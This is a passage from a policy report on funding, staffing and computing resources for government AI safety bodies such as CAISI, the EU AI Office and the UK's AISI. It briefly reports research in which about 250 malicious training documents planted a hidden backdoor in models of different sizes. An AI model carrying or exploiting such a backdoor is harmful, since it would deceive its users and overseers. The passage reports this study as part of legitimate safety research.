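Congress can write exceptions, which officials call anomalies, into a stopgap. In late November the White House asked for a 12-page list of them, including $5 billion for missile defence, more than $21 billion for submarines, $2 billion for a return to the moon and $70 million to watch for biological threats and infectious diseases. Neither Rosenberg nor Akin mentions CAISI, though both describe only part of the list. An extra $8.5 million for CAISI to the end of March would be tiny compared with the submarine money.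 If CAISI is missing from the list, the reason is more likely that nobody with enough influence thought the matter urgent than that it would cost too much.

The election has added a reason to delay the final spending bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate's spending committee, wants a short stopgap into the new year so that her party can shape the final bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). CAISI might do better under those bills, but it would get the money later.

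### Permission to spend

Several members of Congress have tried to secure CAISI's future through another kind of law, an authorisation, which gives a body a legal basis and names a sum that Congress may grant it later. CAISI has never had one of its own, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it about as easily as the last one renamed it. An authorisation would make closing the centre harder but would not itself provide any money.

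The *American Leadership in AI Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, would have NIST establish CAISI "subject to the availability of appropriations". The bill authorises $10 million for 2027 and no amount for later years, although its section on CAISI would stay in force for six years.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, goes further, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren,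 the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the amendment.

Both bills authorise less for 2027 than the $27 million the administration had already requested. Appropriators can and often do exceed an authorised amount, but a low figure in law gives them an excuse not to.

*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes a summer bill by Obernolte that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The newspaper may mean the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Representative Lori Trahan. That bill grew out of a June draft that would have written CAISI into law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan circulated an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but no text has followed so far. The $100 million figure matches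 the amendment that Obernolte withdrew, not H.R. 9363 or Lieu's bill, so the newspaper may have confused the amendment with the bill. The figure is best treated as unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, the bill only proposes to permit a later grant.

| Measure | Amount for CAISI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending act | Up to $10m | Law; the fiscal year ended on 30 September |
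| Stopgap budget | About $10m a year, pro rata | In force until 11 December |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27m ($28m on NIST's slides) | Not granted |
| House 2027 spending bill | A share of $725m for NIST's laboratories | Not law |
| Senate 2027 spending bill | A share of NIST's research money | Draft released 12 November; not passed |
| H.R. 9363 | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by committee in June; permits money only |
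| American Leadership in AI Act | $10m for 2027 | Introduced in April; permits money only |
| Obernolte's summer bill | Reportedly $100m a year, 2027–2029 | Unconfirmed; would permit money only |

Only the first two rows show money. A government could quote any of the other rows to look generous, and a reader who added them up would get a large total that represents almost no funding.

### The case for spending less

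Hardly anyone in Washington argues publicly that CAISI has enough funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it had to attract talented people for "tours of duty" when they could easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte told him that the real need was probably close to $100 million a year. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories had sent the House appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum (ARI, 2026). The signatories included universities, technology companies and the Institute for Progress.

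The case against increasing CAISI's budget is mostly about the government as a whole. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, House Republicans say their bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and returns them to their core missions. The bill would spend $670 million less than in 2026. This is a reasonable argument for requiring evidence that each new programme, including CAISI, is worth funding. But the same Republicans want to invest in countering China, and part of CAISI's job is to test Chinese models. The administration requested an increase for CAISI while asking for a much smaller NIST, so a wish to cut spending doesn't by itself explain keeping CAISI's funding flat at $10 million.

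A better argument for restraint is that nobody knows the right amount of funding, as Obernolte conceded when he withdrew his amendment. NIST also left a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, and a small centre that has lost directors might struggle to spend 2.7 times its old budget well in a single year. But the uncommitted money is weaker evidence than it seems, because President Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025, and an agency that is not allowed to hire will underspend however much work it has. Uncertainty about whether CAISI needs $60 million or $100 million is a poor reason to keep its budget at $10 million, when even the Institute for Progress's limited version would cost $26 million.

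Other critics doubt the mission itself. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's supporters in Congress have taken seriously the fear that a testing centre will grow into a regulator. Lieu's bill would not oblige companies to share data with the centre, and it would stop any government body from using what a company tells the centre to regulate that company. The 2027 request makes a similar concession by promising evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". These concessions may have helped CAISI survive a change of government, but they leave the centre with little to offer people who think that voluntary tests are not enough.

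MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November with a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If Congress took this approach, some of the money for testing would presumably go to the agency instead of CAISI. The agency would need enough reviewers from the first day, because a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

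## How specialists are hired and kept

After a legislature funds new posts, the agency still has to fill them, which can take longer than getting the money. Managers at the EU AI Office had unusually good notice, knowing two years ahead that its enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026, but the office was still short of specialists on that date.

### From an approved post to a working specialist

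Public bodies usually assign each post a grade with a set salary range, which treats officials equally but doesn't account for what a candidate could earn elsewhere. The AI Office offered legal and policy officers about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, with little tax, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). The office's postings that Transformer reviewed in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn a million dollars or more, which is more than eight times the top of that range.

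Matching company pay, at a million dollars each for the 38 people in the office's safety unit, would use up about 70 percent of the whole office's starting budget of €46.5 million ($55 million). Doubling their present pay would add only $4.6 million, about 8 percent of that budget, even if all 38 were at the top of the range. They would still earn far less than in industry, but some people want to do public work and can't afford an enormous pay cut. The pay scale seems to be a bigger obstacle than the budget. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the scales leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

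Advertising is fairly quick. The calls for legal and policy officers were open from mid-December 2024 to 15 January, about a month including Christmas. Selection is slower. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Presumably those with the most offers leave first. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* describes the process for the technology specialists that the office sought in March 2024. Candidates register, officials pick the best matches, and those people may then have to take computer-based multiple-choice tests or attend an interview. Applicants needed only a master's degree in a relevant subject and at least a year's experience.

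The AI Office also has fewer candidates to choose from than a company does. Its staff must be EU citizens, and managers feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth thinks this balance is an unwritten political wish and not a rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI specialists are EU citizens, and that many of those in demand move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

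Some recruits then need a security clearance, for instance to work on classified tests of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Investigators check a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past addresses. At the highest levels this takes months, and usually longer for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have. Recruits can do other work while they wait, but can't join the classified tests. The need for clearances also limits how far a government can rely on outsiders. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory reviews of powerful models, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers.

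Finally, the recruit has to learn the job. An engineer from a company may never have gathered evidence that has to stand up in court, and a lawyer may never have seen a model tested. If advertising takes one month, selection four, the notice period two and training three, the specialist is fully at work ten months after advertising begins, even if clearance adds no delay. NIST's budget request for CAISI implied that a post takes about three months to fill, which looks optimistic by comparison.

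Senior posts can take much longer to fill. Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Nineteen months later, just before enforcement of the AI Act rules began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

### The EU AI Office

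The AI Office has hired more slowly than planned. The Commission had promised it more than 140 staff for its opening in June 2024, but that December the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) set a target of about 140 by the end of 2025. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put the total at 145 in late July 2026, which means the office had grown by fewer than 20 people in about ten months.

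The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who ran the whole office, stood in. During that time the unit produced its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse. According to tportal, he is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and research funding but not directly on AI safety. A head who knows how the Commission reaches decisions can be a reasonable choice if his staff know the models, but a year and a half is a long time to take to appoint an existing official.

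Some of the people below him clearly do know the models. Early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Keeping such people has been harder. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the time enforcement began. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

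Published counts of the staff differ, partly because they cover different groups. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts the safety unit together with the compliance unit, which handles regulation more generally.

| Date in 2026 | Number | Who it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Over 40 | Safety unit | Agence Europe |
| 28 July | 36 | Safety unit | Stan |
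| 30 July | 38 | Safety unit | Soares |
| 30 July | 34 | Compliance unit | Soares |
| 30 July | 145 | Whole office | Soares |
| About 1 August | 37 | Safety unit | tportal |
| About 1 August | 71 | Safety and compliance units | Politis |
| Late September | About 40 | Safety unit | Uuk |

Most of these figures fit together. The 37 people in the safety unit and the 34 in the compliance unit make 71. The counts of 36, 37 and 38 could differ because one person resigned or because only some counts include the head. The June figure of "over 40" is harder to explain, unless several people left that summer or the Commission included some temporary staff. The safest estimate is that just under 40 people, about a quarter of the office, were overseeing the riskiest models when the powers began. Another quarter worked on compliance, and the rest were in other units, including one for excellence in AI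 and robotics.

The 38 recruits that Fortune reported would fill extra posts that the Commission has proposed, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares notes. In July the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts, presumably much the same ones, to be filled over 2027. It reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. It wanted technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the new staff will be able to test a model.

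The 38 posts may also be for work other than overseeing frontier models. The office has just become responsible for supervising AI systems that model makers build on their own models, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission had estimated that a supervisory role of this kind would need 53 people. If all 38 posts are for that role, they fall 15 short and add nobody to the oversight of frontier models. In another July advertisement, weeks before enforcement was due to begin, the European Commission (2026) sought an administrative assistant whose main tasks might include helping to recruit staff for these new duties.

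The office grew from about 85 people in December 2024 to 145 in July 2026, or roughly three a month. Adding 38 more would take a year at that rate, but more than a year and a half at the slower rate since autumn 2025. Some experienced people will leave as the new ones arrive. Contract staff can generally work for a total of no more than six years across all the EU institutions, according to the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026). A specialist who joined on such a contract in 2024 would have to leave or find another kind of post by 2030, the year by which the think tank Pour Demain wants the team to reach 160.

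The small team started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after the office's powers began, according to the legal site Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers.

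But checking a company's answers, including any claim to have fixed a problem, takes much more work than sending the request. The second set alone covers about one company per member of the compliance unit, and those people have other duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed.

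Campaigners have asked for different things in their letters to EU leaders. In July, researchers and civil-society groups mainly urged the Commission to use its powers in full. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the heads of government that the toughest duties in the Act rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much compute a company used or how its model did in tests. This is the strongest case for more staff, because nobody can do that work properly at present.

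Until then the office has to choose what to look at. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the July letter, wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to cover biological risks and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Swedish business site Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, because headlines should not steer enforcement. Both are right about the risks they name. The office could do most of what they both want with 150 people, but it will neglect something with fewer than 40.

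### A start-up inside a ministry

AISI hired four times as fast as the AI Office. Its staff grew from a little over 150 in late 2024 to around 250 by August 2025, or by about 12 people a month. About 90 of the 250 were technical staff. Its senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

AISI started with more than twice as much money, which explains part of this, but its founders also freed it from many of the usual rules. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the institute was free to behave like "great startups within government". It could pay more than a typical civil service job, and it advertised many technical roles as open to nearly all nationalities. A Canadian researcher living in London could therefore apply to AISI but not to the AI Office.

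The comparison is a little unfair to Brussels. AISI doesn't enforce a law, so it needs fewer lawyers and its mistakes are less likely to end up in court. It can also concentrate on advanced models, while much of the AI Office promotes AI or supervises other uses of it. But neither difference explains why a safety unit that needs engineers has to recruit them on ordinary terms. Uuk raised the first difference himself and still found it hard to understand why the EU was so much less ambitious.

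A weakness of the British approach is that AISI's freedom depends on ministers who are willing to make exceptions. A later government could put its staff back on ordinary pay, and people with offers from AI companies would probably notice before Parliament did, because the institute could stay open with no visible cut to its budget.

### CAISI without a director

The American institute also hired well at first. Within about three months it had recruited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety, according to the Centre for Future Generations. It has since struggled to keep anyone in charge.

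In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brussels did much the same when Sioli stood in at the safety unit, and in both cases the person in charge also had a much larger organisation to run. This probably hurts recruitment too, because a researcher considering giving up most of a private salary for two years will want to know who the boss will be and whether the centre's work will still matter in a year.

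CAISI has also stopped publishing its test reports. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and ABC News was still reporting the halt in November. The centre may still be testing, since its agreements with companies allow for classified work, but outsiders can no longer judge what it does. NIST promised evaluations for 2027 in its budget request, but that promise has little value while the centre doesn't publish its results.

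Meanwhile CAISI's officials are moving closer to the White House. In October the broadcaster CNA, citing The Information, said three of them would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

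A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think that being nearer to the President would put CAISI's testers close to where decisions are made, and could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios has already told Congress that the centre could use more money, and its budget has stayed flat under its present, independent arrangements.

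Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the longer version of the same story, quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who thinks the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line especially worries critics because Congress can't easily tell who ordered what.

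The reports stopped before the news of the move, which might suggest that the White House was not responsible, but they also stopped after Lutnick had invited White House officials in, so the timing doesn't settle the matter. The centre's next actions will be better evidence. If it publishes critical findings about an American company's model and gets a larger budget, the favourable interpretation will look right. If it gets the money and publishes nothing, it will have more staff but the public will know no more about the models. So far it has neither published such findings nor received the increase.

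### When the reviewers run out

Understaffing does the most damage when a law sets a deadline for the reviewers and lets the company go ahead if they miss it. Under Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have up to 60 days, including an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would also generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, unless the government missed the deadline.

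Suppose a team has 36 specialists, about the size of the EU's safety unit, and each review takes eight of them. The team can run four reviews at once. That leaves four people, too few for another review, so a fifth model has to wait.

Whether the wait matters depends on how long a review takes. If five models arrive on the same day and each review takes 30 days, the team finishes the first four on day 30 and the fifth on day 60, just within the extended deadline. If each review takes 45 days, the team can't start the fifth until day 46. On day 60, when the developer may release the model, the reviewers are only a third of the way through.

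A team like this can have enough capacity for a year's reviews but still have a queue in some months and nothing to do in others, because companies often release models within weeks of their rivals. If each review takes 45 days and the team does four at a time, it can complete about 32 a year. If six developers each submit one new model and three substantial modifications a year, which the bill also covers, the team will have 24 reviews to do.

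Small changes in staff can have large effects or none. If each review takes eight specialists, a unit of 36 can run four at once. Four more specialists would allow a fifth review. Four resignations would make no difference, but a fifth would leave 31 people, enough for only three reviews. In practice the unit can probably run fewer reviews than its headcount suggests, because that figure includes managers and people who write guidance. If a third of the 36 do such work, the remaining 24 can run only three reviews. And if every review needs a virologist and the team has two, it can run only two.

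AI agents make each review longer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the final booking was right, and could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Someone has to go through every step to find it, and a small team will be tempted to check only the result.

The drafters let models through automatically because, without a time limit, an underfunded agency could hold up a product for a year by being slow, and a hostile government could cut the agency's funding on purpose to block AI altogether. But under the bill, understaffing mostly harms the public and hardly affects the developer. If companies had to wait for a finished review, they would have a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers. As a compromise, the bill could let the agency pause the deadline for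 the models that worry it most, or restrict the release of a delayed model to a limited group of users. Either option would be safer than automatic release, though the agency would still need staff.

The EU has no such deadline, because companies there don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. When the office is short of staff, models still go on sale, and it examines some of them later or not at all, which is harder to notice.

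### Borrowed staff and industry ties

Governments that can't hire enough specialists can borrow them. The European Commission (2024) asked member states to lend the AI Office 20 people for a year, with a possible extension: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. Such secondments are quick and cheap for the borrower, because the home government normally keeps paying the salary. But they don't create new specialists. National authorities also have to enforce parts of the AI Act, and a small country that lends the AI Office its only good machine-learning engineer may have nobody left to do that work.

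Short stays also lose a larger share of paid time to training. If a newcomer needs three months to become useful, a one-year secondment gives nine months of full work, or 75 percent of the time paid for. Over four years, the share is 94 percent. The same applies to the "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants for CAISI. They suit people who would never become career civil servants, but two years is about the shortest tour that makes sense.

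The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on difficult cases. The panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began. Some of the experts probably know more than anyone on the staff, but most have other jobs, so they can't replace people who work on a case every day for months.

AI companies have by far the most specialists to lend, but borrowing from them is the riskiest choice. Someone on loan from one still depends on it for a salary and a career, and would be seeing rivals' secrets or judging their own employer's model. Public bodies could use such people to build tools or train staff but should keep them out of reviews. Universities are a better source. American agencies can already borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under a 1970 law, and a professor has less to gain from a favorable verdict, though many AI researchers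 at universities also get research money or consulting work from the companies.

Hiring former company staff is usually worth the risk. Möller has worked inside Google, so he may recognise an inadequate answer to an information request that would satisfy somebody who has only read about such companies. But specialists who expect to return to industry may avoid making enemies there. The usual remedies are to make them sell their shares, keep them off cases about their old employer and impose a waiting period before they can return. Keeping them off those cases causes little disruption, since they can work on another company's model, unless most of the team came from the same company. A long waiting period does more harm, because it deters people who see government as a two-year break from their careers.

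Higher pay eases the shortage of specialists and makes them less dependent on future employers, because people who can afford to stay have less reason to please the next employer. But a pay rise won't do much if their contracts run out anyway. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has asked the Commission for secure contracts as well as competitive salaries, and the EU could offer its safety specialists permanent posts without raising their pay.

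## How researchers get computing power and access to models

A newly hired specialist can do little without chips for experiments and, for much of the work, access to a company's model. Governments can supply the chips but usually have to ask the company for access to the model, and most projects need both at once.

### What researchers use the compute for

Researchers measure compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices an hour on an H100, an Nvidia GPU common in research, at $2.50.

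Evaluations of AI agents have become expensive. Testing nine models once each on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, about $40,000. A single run is weak evidence because an agent's results vary from run to run. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running all the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. With older question-and-answer tests, researchers could use a hundredth of the compute and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reductions so far are by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

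*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Waiting would be cheaper, because the price of running a model with given abilities soon falls. But by then many more people can afford to use those abilities, including for harm.

Some researchers train small models from scratch, since they can't rerun a company's training to see what caused a behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, at about 1 percent of the total. The share of misaligned answers on its main set of test questions fell from 45 to 9 percent. Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $50,000 at Hugging Face's rate, and the team couldn't afford to repeat runs to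 measure how much the results vary by chance. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a follow-up study could be much cheaper. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of why image generators produce unsafe pictures, used about 3,400 H100-hours for its original experiments, including 21 training runs.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. A small study may need only one chip, but building tools that cover a whole model takes more compute. Google DeepMind used more than a fifth as much compute to build Gemma Scope, a public set of such tools released in 2024, as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That would be very roughly 40,000 hours of H100 time, or $100,000. Other researchers can use the tools at little cost.

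Automated research agents use compute both for reasoning and for running experiments. The ResearchGym benchmark gives an agent problems from published machine-learning papers without the original solutions. The agent must propose ideas, train models and try to beat the papers' baseline results. Hugging Face estimates that five tasks, with three attempts at each, take about 360 GPU-hours and cost $540 to $1,260. Those attempts have tight limits on time and spending, and a team using agents for its own research would probably want to run many more attempts.

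### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on public supercomputers. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It came into service in July 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the resource's early users had only about 400 Intel chips in Cambridge. Isambard-AI had no more chips in April 2026 than at launch, though the government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

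New users normally start with the Gateway route, described in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the national research funder. Applicants need a contract with an eligible British organisation, and the contract must outlast the project. They fill in an online form about the project, the team and the compute they want, and upload answers for a reviewer to score. A member of the delivery team checks what is new about the project's use of AI, what the project will produce and how it supports government priorities.

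Every two weeks, officials allocate the available compute. They start with the best applications, use a partial lottery if needed, and give priority to people who haven't used the machines before. A successful applicant gets an offer letter, completes an equality form and receives a link to her project. She then fetches a digital certificate to log in, and either submits a job to the machine's queue or works interactively in a notebook (Alam 2026, *AIRRPORT*).

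UKRI estimates that the process takes a month from application to access. Under the rules UKRI (2025) published the previous November, it could take up to two months. A month is quick for a public scheme, but unsuccessful applicants have to apply again to be considered later.

The award is up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which researchers must use within three months. That is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. It would have covered the original experiments in *No Safe Dose* but only half of one full training run by Tice and colleagues. A researcher who has used 90 percent of her hours can ask for another 5,000, but the total would still be too small for that training run.

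UKRI provides no money with the compute, and companies and non-profits doing applied work have to pay for part of the project themselves. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the compute can cover at most 70 percent of the project's cost. If the award is worth $25,000, the organisation has to contribute about $11,000 of its own.

Larger awards come through occasional calls. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year if every chip ran continuously. Applications closed on 17 July, and projects could start on 24 August at the earliest. That five-week wait is short, but a team whose need for compute arose in August had already missed the call. Each applicant must also review up to five rival proposals, and UKRI rejects the applications of those who don't finish on time.

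The call's priorities include fusion, medicine, materials and quantum technology, but not AI safety. A safety team could apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms, though it would compete with projects much closer to what the government asked for. Officials can pause projects to make room for urgent national needs, which could interrupt a safety study or free up chips for an emergency test of a dangerous model.

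Other routes mainly serve businesses. UKRI's Rapid Access route is for small and medium-sized companies developing AI products. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes much larger awards for government-backed start-ups. The table compares each route with the 20,000 hours that Tice and colleagues needed for one run.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Training runs covered |
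|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other bodies | Up to 10,000 | Half |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | 20,000 | 1 |
| AI open access call | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 2.5 to 70 |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups in the government's portfolio | Up to 1 million | Up to 50 |

The share of Isambard-AI's time that goes to safety research seems to be unpublished. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) presents ten of about 1,000 projects, two of them on AI safety. The university presumably chose the ten for variety, so the true share could be far below 20 percent. In one of the two safety projects, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden backdoor in models of very different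 sizes. The other is the study by Tice and colleagues.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in both projects. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute, while for most researchers, every open call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. AISI has used the machine since the pilot phase for work ranging from daily coding to large training runs, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). It can also help outsiders get time there, as it did for Geodesic Research, a small non-profit. A contact at AISI may therefore be more useful to a safety group than a good application to an open call.

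One percent of Isambard-AI's theoretical yearly capacity is about 480,000 GPU-hours, enough for 24 full training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Safety researchers could therefore do a lot with a small reserved share. A project to build language models for Welsh and other British languages has already used more than 480,000 GPU-hours.

### American and European supercomputers

The US National Science Foundation opened the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot matched researchers with cloud credits from companies and time on existing government supercomputers, rather than building one large machine like Isambard-AI, so its capacity depended on what its partners offered. Researchers at American universities and non-profits could apply, as could some small companies with federal grants.

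Applicants wrote a short proposal listing the resources they wanted. If reviewers approved it, the pilot matched them with a provider, and they had to open an account there and adapt their code to its machines. The first call focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the pilot announced its first 35 projects that May, a little over three months after it opened. It later accepted proposals in many other fields, so the share for safety has probably fallen.

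European researchers can apply to EuroHPC, a partnership that runs the EU's shared supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. Applicants generally have to work in the EU or another participating country.

In 2025 EuroHPC opened fast routes to computing time for companies working on AI. One offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours within about two working days of an application, and another offered up to 50,000, five times the Gateway award, within about four. University scientists, including those in alignment groups, had to use separate calls with fixed deadlines and expert review, which take longer. Neither the company routes nor the university calls reserved time for safety research.

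### Nvidia's pledge and the American science programme

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing power over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It will pay for time at British cloud companies. Most of the computing time is for the wider safety and security research community, with a smaller part for Oxford's BOLD lab, University College London's SOFAIR lab and Imperial College London, whose work includes robot safety.

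At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the $50 million pledge buys 20 million GPU-hours a year, about what 2,300 chips deliver running continuously. That is equivalent to reserving about 42 percent of Isambard-AI for safety and security. If Nvidia values its hours at $5 each, the pledge buys half as much.

Twenty million hours would cover 1,000 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues every year, probably far more than Britain's safety researchers could design and analyse. Because Nvidia is giving computing capacity and not cash, the pledge can't pay for more researchers or other things that testers need. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

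Nvidia has yet to agree on the cloud providers, technical design and commercial terms. In its announcement, it gave no start date and did not say who would choose the projects. Who chooses them matters because Nvidia has commercial interests in the results. It wants some of the research to use its own security software, and companies that trust AI agents will presumably buy more chips to run them. The research may still be good, but independent reviewers should choose the projects.

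In July 2026, American agencies committed 20 times as much for a different purpose, speeding up scientific research with AI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department. The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money comes from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. Much of it may therefore be money that would otherwise have paid for other science.

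The Genesis Mission treats AI as a tool, so a project succeeds if it helps scientists discover something, such as a better battery material. Nobody on the project has to find out whether the model would deceive its users or help somebody attack a power grid. The White House wants the world's leading system for AI in science, and safety research contributes to that only indirectly, so the $5 billion shouldn't count as safety funding, even though it is public money for AI research. Most of Britain's AI Research Resource shouldn't count either, because the government set it up mainly to support science and economic growth. Nvidia's pledge, by contrast, is for research on how agents fail and how to prevent it.

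### Permission to use the models

Companies keep the weights of their most capable models on their own machines. A researcher with ten thousand hours on Isambard-AI can therefore run open models, whose weights anyone can download, but can't use that time to query GPT or Claude.

For closed models, most outside testers depend on the company's permission and cannot insist on more time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to the voluntary arrangement, under which "you have to stay on their good side". Companies may also be in a hurry to release.

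Even AISI relies on developers' goodwill for early access to models. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of a parliamentary debate, the government attributes this access to developers' respect for the institute. This arrangement has worked fairly well so far, but OpenAI and Anthropic can still withhold new models.

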